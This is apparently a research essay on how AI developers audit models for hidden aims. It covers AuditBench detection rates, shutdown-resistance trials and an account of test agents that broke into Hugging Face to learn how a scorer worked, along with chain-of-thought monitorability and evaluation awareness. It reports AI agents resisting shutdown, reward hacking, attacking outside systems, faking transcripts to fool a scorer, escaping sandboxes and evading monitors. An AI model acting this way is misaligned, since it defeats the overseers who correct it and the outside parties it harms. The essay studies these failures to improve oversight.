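Three further tools get the model to produce text in an unusual way. One starts the model's answer, another has it write what a user might say, and a third has it continue plain text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to be discreet as an assistant may be less discreet in another role. When the investigator wrote the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than before (34.5% to 35.0%). When a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 51.6% with started answers, 53.2% with invented user messages and 58.0% with continued text. These were the three best tools, and none reads the model's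 internals.

The five interpretability tools included sparse autoencoders, a simpler method related to the Jacobian lens, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The other two steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had the same secrecy training but had learned from examples, they made almost no difference. On the more secretive models of both kinds, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than without them.

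One success involved a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder helped by showing features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to keep asking about policy until the bias appeared. But the investigator found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that don't look inside the model.

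Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everybody else normally. A company should fear a model that behaves differently towards the people who assess it, and this is a small version of that. The investigator rarely found the behaviour by talking to the model, and no interpretability tool helped. With the tool that invents user messages, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated staff of different AI laboratories.

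### Why evidence did not always lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested some tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this easier test often did not improve the investigation.

The investigator never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could start the model's answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. This is why the versions that generated their own prompts did much better.

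Other tools drew the investigator away from methods that would have worked. Petri, an automated system that puts a model through prepared scenarios, supplied summaries of its 50 most worrying conversations. With these summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of the runs where it read them, it used its questions to test for problems that Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation. Compared with conversation alone, the summaries raised its success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 of 64 on the model that withholds information to protect animals. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. With steering towards honesty, the rate was only 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults that they didn't have and the investigator followed these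 up.

In a third group of cases, the investigator had the evidence but didn't understand it. For the model that hard-codes expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. A person who already knew the answer would see the connection at once, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coding. It also mistook descriptions of the increasingly peppy model for evidence of sycophancy.

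Some of this failure is probably due to Haiku 4.5 being a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap, but any investigator would still have to think of the right hypothesis.

### What a clean result is worth

These rates can replace the invented detection rates in the earlier calculation. Suppose a company puts the probability of a dangerous hidden aim at 10% before the audit, and that the audit wrongly accuses 5% of sound models. If it finds a share $d$ of hidden aims, the probability that a model has one after a clean result is

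$$\frac{0.10\,(1-d)}{0.10\,(1-d)+0.90\times0.95}.$$

| Audit and models | Share of hidden behaviours found | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, on models that learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, on all 56 models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Conversation only, on all 56 models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Average over tools, on models that learned from examples and had the stronger secrecy training | 22.2% | 8.3% |

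At the 6.7% release threshold worked out earlier, the company should release the model after a clean result from the best tool, but not after one from conversation. The audit can change the company's decision only if its detection rate is at least about 39%.

Whether a clean result justifies release also depends on the company's starting estimate, so two people who disagree about that estimate can draw opposite conclusions from the same audit. With the best tool, a clean result justifies release only if the starting estimate was below 13.9%. With conversation, the threshold is 9.5%. If the estimate was below 6.7%, the company would have released the model without an audit, although an alarm could still stop the release.

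Running the same audit again may not help much, because the investigator's 58% success rate is an average over models, and its success varied greatly between them. Two searches would find 82% of hidden aims if each had an independent 58% chance of success, but a second search would add nothing if the investigator always found some aims and never found others. The money would be better spent on a different tool, since Petri and ordinary conversation were good at finding different things.

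### How far the rates carry over

The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and AuditBench can't be used to measure it because all 56 of its models have hidden behaviors. The decision to release a model after a clean result depends little on this rate. With the best tool, the company could still release the model unless the audit falsely accused more than about 35% of sound models. The rate matters much more for interpreting an accusation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an accusation raises the probability of a hidden aim from 10% to 56%, but at 20% it raises it only to 24%. The company would hold the model back in either case, because both probabilities are far above the threshold, but at a 20% rate it would hold back one sound model in five. A rate that high is a real possibility, given the many false accusations in the sandbagging game.

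A more serious problem is that the investigator submits ten guesses whatever it has found, so no run in AuditBench ends with a clean result. A judge who knows the answer picks out the right guess. A real audit has no such judge, so the company would have to follow up all ten guesses with new trials. If each follow-up wrongly confirmed a false guess 0.5% of the time, about 5% of sound models would receive a false alarm. At 2% per follow-up, 18% would. The follow-ups would also miss some correct guesses. To keep the overall detection rate above 39%, they would have to confirm slightly more than two thirds of the correct guesses that the best tool produced.

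Some correct guesses may also be luck. An investigator that never spoke to the model could list ten common chatbot faults, and if two of the 14 behaviours were on the list, it would be right 14% of the time.

It is less clear whether planted aims are easier to find than aims that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues think they may be, for much the same reason as Nanda, and their results suggest another reason. Text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, presumably because those models could reproduce similar text. The invented user messages revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic in a similar way, because they resembled the user messages in the training examples. An aim that developed gradually over millions of rewarded tasks might leave no such text behind. On the more secretive models trained on examples, no tool raised the success rate by more than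 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models.

A real hidden aim may also be easier to find than the ones in AuditBench. Ordinary training may produce an aim without also training the model to deny it, and the AuditBench models confessed far more readily before their secrecy training. A company can read its own training data, employ human auditors, and run a better investigator than Haiku 4.5 for much longer than 25,000 tokens. An aim with wide consequences might also show up in more situations than a fondness for inanimate objects, one of the 14 behaviors AuditBench tests.

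I would not treat 58% as the detection rate for any model now on sale.

The rates in the table range from 22.2% to 86.6%, even though only the training method and the tools were changed on a single base model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which training method best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. If a company's decision depends on where in that range its own model falls, it needs to plant aims in copies of that model and measure how often audits find them.

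### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

Developers have begun to use interpretability in release decisions, and Anthropic's system cards describe this use in some detail. Developers use it largely to examine whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, a question AuditBench does not answer.

Anthropic tried using interpretability methods to assess Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. This agrees with the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 and means that the ordinary test scores were slightly too favourable.

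By May 2026 this had become a regular part of the assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a chapter on the model's internals. It covers large-scale monitoring of activations, another attempt to suppress evaluation awareness, and preliminary evidence that the model thought about how its work would be graded without writing this down. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests and graders seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour, but called both trends worth watching.

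Anthropic used internal evidence to examine Claude Mythos 5's conduct more directly. Its analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping when it acted recklessly, so stating the rules more clearly might not be enough to stop it. This doesn't show that the model overstepped in pursuit of a hidden aim, since a model can knowingly break a rule just to finish the task.

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic put its internal analyses of the model under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". The main evidence was behavioural. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught it trying to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions checked. Anthropic judged that the model made these attempts to finish the user's task, and rated the overall alignment risk "very low".

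Five weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's earlier assessments of individual models had supported a lower rating.

The rating was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, and it acknowledges that the audit still has limits. A high score is evidence about the behaviours that the scenarios bring out. To estimate from it the probability that the model has no hidden aim, one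 would need to know how the same audit scores models with planted aims.

Outside testing didn't fill this gap. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

The need for internal evidence grew with the next release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 than in those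 of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research. If all of these together find nothing, how much that should lower the probability of a hidden aim depends on how often they would detect one in a model that suspects an audit. The AuditBench rates are a poor guide to that because they come from a much weaker model.

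## Establishing why a system acted as it did

People who investigate an incident know what the system did and have to work out which goal led to it, whereas an auditor looks for a goal that may not exist. In the predictive sense of "goal", a goal was the system's motive if the system would have acted differently without it.

The right remedy depends on why the system acted as it did. Suppose a customer tells an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes her old invoices. If it misread "tidy" as permission to delete, clearer instructions should solve the problem. If training rewarded it for leaving as few files as possible, the developer has to correct the reward and retrain it, or it will delete files it should keep in other folders too. If it has a lasting aim of making its work hard to check, the company should take away its access while somebody investigates. A company that mistook the last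 case for the first would reword the instruction, see the deletions stop, and restore the agent's access while it still had that aim.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to switch them off. The peer-reviewed version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to work through a simple series of questions, fetching them one at a time. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a message partway through warned the model that requesting the next question would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

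Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. How often they did this varied greatly between models and also depended on the wording and position of the instructions. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it should worry developers who rely on standing rules.

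In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's test. They read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal, rather than acting from self-preservation, the obvious and more alarming explanation. When they changed the prompt to say explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

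One of Palisade's researchers replied that he and Nanda agree that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general motive to survive. But he thought people had misunderstood the reanalysis, and that nobody yet understood models' motives, or how training shapes them, well enough to be satisfied. Palisade had also tried a series of stronger wordings, up to one that put shutdown above every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

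"Ambiguity" may also be too kind a word. One of Palisade's milder wordings asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it hadn't completed the task, which is hard to misread. A model could understand this perfectly well and still give it less weight than finishing. The candidate explanations, and what each predicts, are roughly these:

| Explanation | Shutdown interrupts the task | The same, but the prompt gives shutdown priority | Shutdown comes when no task is left |
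|---|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges which instruction comes first | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| It has a drive to finish that yields to explicit orders | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| It has a drive to finish that outweighs explicit orders | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| It has a drive to keep running that yields to explicit orders | Resists | Complies | Resists |
| It has a drive to keep running that outweighs explicit orders | Resists | Resists | Resists |

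For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change of prompt rules out the third and fifth explanations, at least in this setting, but doesn't distinguish between the other three. The model's written reasoning counts against a drive to keep running, and a trial with no task left would test for that more directly. A tester could separate misjudgement from a drive to finish by asking the model, in another conversation, which instruction takes precedence. If it answers "shutdown" but still resists, it understood the instruction.

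*Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes the claim that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future models will probably do so even when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's trials support the first claim, but it is much less clear whether they support the second. The paper sets one model aside and suggests that most of the results for the other twelve might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

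I think the reanalysis is more reassuring about the model's motive than about our ability to control it. A company that halts a system in an emergency may not have told it beforehand to put shutdown ahead of its task, and a drive to finish tasks would then be as much of an obstacle as a drive to survive. The company should keep the off-switch out of the model's reach whichever drive it has. But the motive does affect when to expect trouble. A drive to finish should cause trouble mainly when work is incomplete, while a drive to keep running could also cause it during retraining, replacement by a successor, or anything else that threatens the model.

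### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program by using one specified weakness, and was told that any other approach would fail.

In the first public account of their motive, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and suggested that they might not have considered this cheating. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that they often knew they were doing something nobody had intended.

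Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that about 1,200 agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their unedited chains of thought. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

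The best evidence that they weren't simply stealing answers is that, within hours of setting up the board, they had already found an unintended way to work out the flag for any task. But the paper that describes ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. In fact, OpenAI's version made no such check, and submitting the flag would have earned full marks. They spent the following days looking for ways to make an illegitimate answer look legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scorer.

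METR also had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one label for each. The labellers marked 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. They marked 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the labellers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

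Labelling errors could reverse that ranking. Excluding the remaining 10%, two thirds of the agents were labelled as having the scorer as their main motive. If that label was given to 90% of the agents that really were after the scorer, but also to 60% of those that wanted solutions, then only 22% would really have been after the scorer. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels carefully. Elsewhere in the investigation, a strict classifier found that 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier and laxer criteria, which included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

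OpenAI's technical report, also published in August, is closer to the July account. It describes the attack as reward hacking, in which the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. In both reports, the agents' larger goal was to pass the test. The reports differ on which instrumental goal mattered more, finding solutions or learning about the scorer. This difference has some practical importance, because a developer who thought the agents were only looking for solutions might hide the solutions better, and agents looking for the scorer would still have had a reason to attack.

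OpenAI also studied how the motive arose, which was outside METR's remit. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Training had also rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

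The test then gave them a strong reason to act on these habits. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. The tendencies behind the incident weren't new, since OpenAI's report describes unauthorised message boards in training two months earlier. The combination of events that led to it may still have been rare, which is why OpenAI calls it an outlier.

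A misread instruction doesn't explain the attack. METR looked for agents that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of their task, and found none. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though they stopped a few. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

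Pursuit of a score doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior either. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help others. Many of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they may have felt they had little to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one of them reasoned. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt when it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. This suggests that agents cared about their own scores and would also help others, particularly when doing so put little of their own score at risk.

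Both reports found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people as well as the scorer. Whenever METR saw agents reason about altering their transcripts, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. The clearest exceptions involved outsiders. For example, one agent gave harmful code an innocent description when it submitted the code to Hugging Face. METR doesn't rule out that its searches missed stronger cases.

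METR has limited confidence in all this, with good reason. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR isn't sure it would have noticed if they had lied. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, and at least 7% contained outputs the agents had faked, apparently as small tests. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report.

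METR's greatest limitation was its lack of access to the main model, which OpenAI had encrypted and closed to researchers. METR therefore couldn't change one thing and see whether the behaviour stopped, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had done with Gemini. If investigators had truthfully told some agents that nobody would check how they got the flag, and those agents had then submitted it and stopped, that would have been much better evidence than any number of labels.

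OpenAI ran one experiment of this general kind. In a new test based on ExploitGym, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. But this changed several things at once, and a model that has learned to cheat may stop when someone reminds it of the rules without having lost the tendency to cheat.

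### How far to trust the written reasoning

Both investigations relied on chains of thought. A chain of thought can help reveal a model's motive only if it mentions what influenced the model, and researchers have several ways to test whether it does.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study that used hints of this kind on QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason at length before answering. These models were substantially more faithful than similar models that don't reason this way, but the study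 tested only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses another method, which needs no hint and looks for contradictions between answers. If a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question swaps the rivers, at least one of its two explanations can't be the whole reason for its answer. Models that reason at length did better on this test too, but still weren't entirely faithful.

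Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning. In an earlier study of Claude models, described in *Lie to Me*, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

These tests show why silence about a motive is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model was trying to please its scorer, and expects a model with this motive to mention it 30% of the time. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the motive, the probability falls only to 41%, by the same arithmetic as for a clean audit. If such a model would mention it 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 9%. An admission is usually more informative than silence, because a model has little reason to write about fooling a scorer unless it is considering doing so.

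The Hugging Face agents often wrote openly about cheating and faking evidence. They showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. One wondered whether anybody was logging its thoughts. This candour makes it more likely that the agents would have mentioned a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff if they had one, so the absence of any such mention is some evidence that they did not.

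The agents' stated reasons for attacking Hugging Face are harder to interpret. METR notes that the agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help, only a broad hope of finding something interesting. Some may have explored mainly because training had rewarded exploring, and then written down a purpose that made sense of it. An investigator who reads only the reasoning could mistake that purpose for the cause.

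Future investigators may learn less from a model's chain of thought. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, as *Lie to Me* explains, because reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that controllability, or how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

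In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI says models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows ability more than inclination. OpenAI hasn't seen Astra hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and believes the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

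That last finding makes an incident less likely, but it doesn't help explain one. If Astra-class agents had attacked Hugging Face, investigators would have had to give less weight to transcripts in which no agent mentioned deceiving people, and more to evidence from the models' internals, of the kind that suggested Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about how its work would be graded without writing this down.

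### A warning from research on apes

Some researchers think that research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, attributes too much to machines. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. In their account, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. The paper advises people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

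For comparison, suppose a chimpanzee sees a swan and signs "water" and then "bird". It may have invented a name for the swan, or it may have named the water and then the bird. People repeat the first interpretation because only that one makes the story memorable, but repeating it doesn't make it more likely to be true.

An April article in Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to keep one another from being switched off. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The article also gave a simpler explanation, that the models were imitating patterns of loyalty in text written by people. The solidarity explanation adds little to the imitation explanation unless the two predict different behavior.

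METR's report has the same problem when it describes agents as altruistic towards their "peers". OpenAI's explanation relies less on human motives. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended the habit to channels they improvised. To choose between these explanations, a tester could check whether agents still help others that can never help them in return, or whether a model trained without the tool helps at all.

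Researchers have partly answered the charge of anecdote. Palisade ran 100,000 trials, and METR counted motives across 100 agents as well as quoting a few of them. Yet even after so many trials, people who agreed about what the models had done still disagreed about why. Changing the prompt, rather than running more trials, narrowed the disagreement. The complaint about theory therefore seems to me the most serious of the three and the one researchers have done least to answer.

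I think investigators can still use words like "motive" if they use them in the predictive sense. For example, someone who says "the agents were trying to pass the test" is making a prediction that could have failed, that the agents with impossible tasks would be the ones to look for another way to pass.

### What an investigator must preserve and test

The Decoder reported in July that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to learn the AI systems' motives and how training and deployment produced them.

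- **The conditions.** Keep the exact instructions, tools, time limits and scoring rules, and note which instructions were in the system prompt.
- **The records.** Keep full transcripts with unedited reasoning, and messages between agents, somewhere the agents can't alter them.
- **The model.** Lock it away from ordinary use, but let approved investigators run it in a sealed environment.
- **The training history.** Find out whether training rewarded similar behaviour, and when it first appeared.
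- **The rival explanations.** Write them down before reading the transcripts, with at least one prediction on which they differ.
- **Reruns.** Change one thing at a time, such as which instruction has priority, whether the task is possible, whether cheating would pay, or whether any task remains.
- **The analysis.** If AI agents label the transcripts, use a model that had no part in the incident, and have people check a random sample of its labels.

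## Whether findings hold outside tests and in stronger systems

Suppose a company tests a coding model in May and finds that it stays within its authorisation. The company then releases the model to customers whose servers are very different from the test environment, trains it further in July to make it faster, and starts work on a larger successor in September. At each step, someone will probably cite the May finding, even though no one has tested the model on the customers' servers, or tested the retrained model or the successor. Bellot and colleagues proved that past good behaviour can't by itself guarantee good behaviour in new conditions, so the company needs other evidence, of a different kind for each step.

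### From tested situations to untested ones

A test is better evidence about untested situations if the developers had no chance to train the model for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests that OpenAI wrote after Astra's training ended. In one, an automated reviewer has just refused the model permission to run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar, and Astra never did. Since Astra can't have learned to pass this test in training, the result is some evidence that it also complies with refusals in other situations.

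It also helps if the test resembles real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Sol and Astra each write a new one using simulated tools. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Sol received 73 flags at level 3 and Astra 34, and neither received any at level 4. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated with Astra. The judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

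The monitor raised no flags in 54,218 tasks, but failures could still occur at a low rate. When $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which here is 0.0055%. At that rate, 10 million tasks would produce about 550 level-4 incidents. The bound applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff and to failures that the monitor would recognise.

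More trials may not solve the problem of evaluation awareness. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. In scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort.

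Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's other tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness.

How much a model's awareness of being tested weakens a clean result depends on which runs it recognises as tests. Suppose a model with a hidden aim would misbehave in 10% of the runs that it takes for real, and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a random half of 100 runs, about 50 informative runs remain. The chance that it behaves well in all of them is about 0.5%, so a clean result is still strong evidence. But if the model recognises every scenario that would tempt it, no informative runs remain, however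 many the testers add. Suppose a company starts with a 10% estimate of a hidden aim, and thinks there is a 70% chance that a model with one would recognise all the tempting scenarios as tests. Clean results can then lower its estimate only to about 7.2%, which is above the 6.7% threshold for release worked out earlier.

Testers can try to remove the runs in which the model mentions a test. When OpenAI did this with the Codex tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, so spoken awareness doesn't explain its advantage there, though unspoken awareness might. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six of the open-weight models it covers. Given a random prompt of each kind, the probe would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.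 A model may not use the information a probe can read, but Sonnet 4.5 evidently did in the blackmail test.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. A model may be careless if it believes it is in a toy environment where its actions don't matter. Test results may therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it, so testers can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model is more dangerous than its results suggest.

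Some systems might pass a test without recognising that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no sabotage when it tested Claude models in 2025, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it was confident of success. A test in which sabotage would probably fail therefore can't show what the model would do if it had a good chance of getting away with it.

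It may still be possible to reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5. The best evidence for release would combine realistic tests, checks of the model's internals for unspoken awareness, and a comparison with real use. If monitoring showed that a failure occurred as often in early customers' use as the company had forecast from its tests, the company would have grounds to trust its forecasts for similar customers.

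### After further training

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and developers often keep changing a model after it is tested. A finding about one version applies to the next only if the training in between did not change the relevant tendency. Developers can't assume this even when the new training is unrelated to that tendency.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack in training led a model to misbehave more widely. Without that result, a developer who saw a model cheating on coding tasks might have treated it as a coding fault and checked only the code. Good conduct can spread too. Training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethics also made its progress reports more honest. In both cases, the developer had to look beyond the training tasks to learn how far the change reached.

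OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, Astra became better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This was unplanned and had not happened to the same extent in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning in any significant way. It found that the change went along with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but it was still investigating the cause. An audit that relied on the chain of thought early in that training run would have become less dependable as the run went on, even if the model's goals had stayed the same.

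Evaluation awareness can also grow during training, which distorts comparisons between versions of a model. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the tests it didn't recognise and never in the tests it did recognise, both before and after such a run, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the training had improved the model's behaviour. Apollo later measured evaluation awareness of 50.6% in Astra, and at that level the measured rate of misbehaviour in this example would be 4.9%.

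To show that a finding survives further training, a developer should run the same tests on the model before and after that training, and measure evaluation awareness both times. If the developer suspects that a particular set of tasks caused a change, it can train two copies of the earlier version for equally long, one with those tasks and one without. A difference between the copies then points to the tasks, whereas a difference between the earlier and later versions could come from anything in the training run. Outside researchers can do some of this with open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, tracks evaluation awareness through four stages of training in the Olmo 3 model family.

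Repeating a full audit after every small update would be expensive, and probably wasteful for most updates. A new audit is most justified when the developer has changed what it rewards in training, since models acquire most of their habits that way, or when rerunning a few old tests gives different results.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

A company cannot test a model it is still planning, so it has to rely on comparisons between earlier models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), from AISI, is the most careful such comparison so far. It tested OpenAI's models on simulated hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, and the researchers recorded whether it attacked any others. Other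 AI models simulated everything outside the model being tested, so no real system was at risk, and the researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

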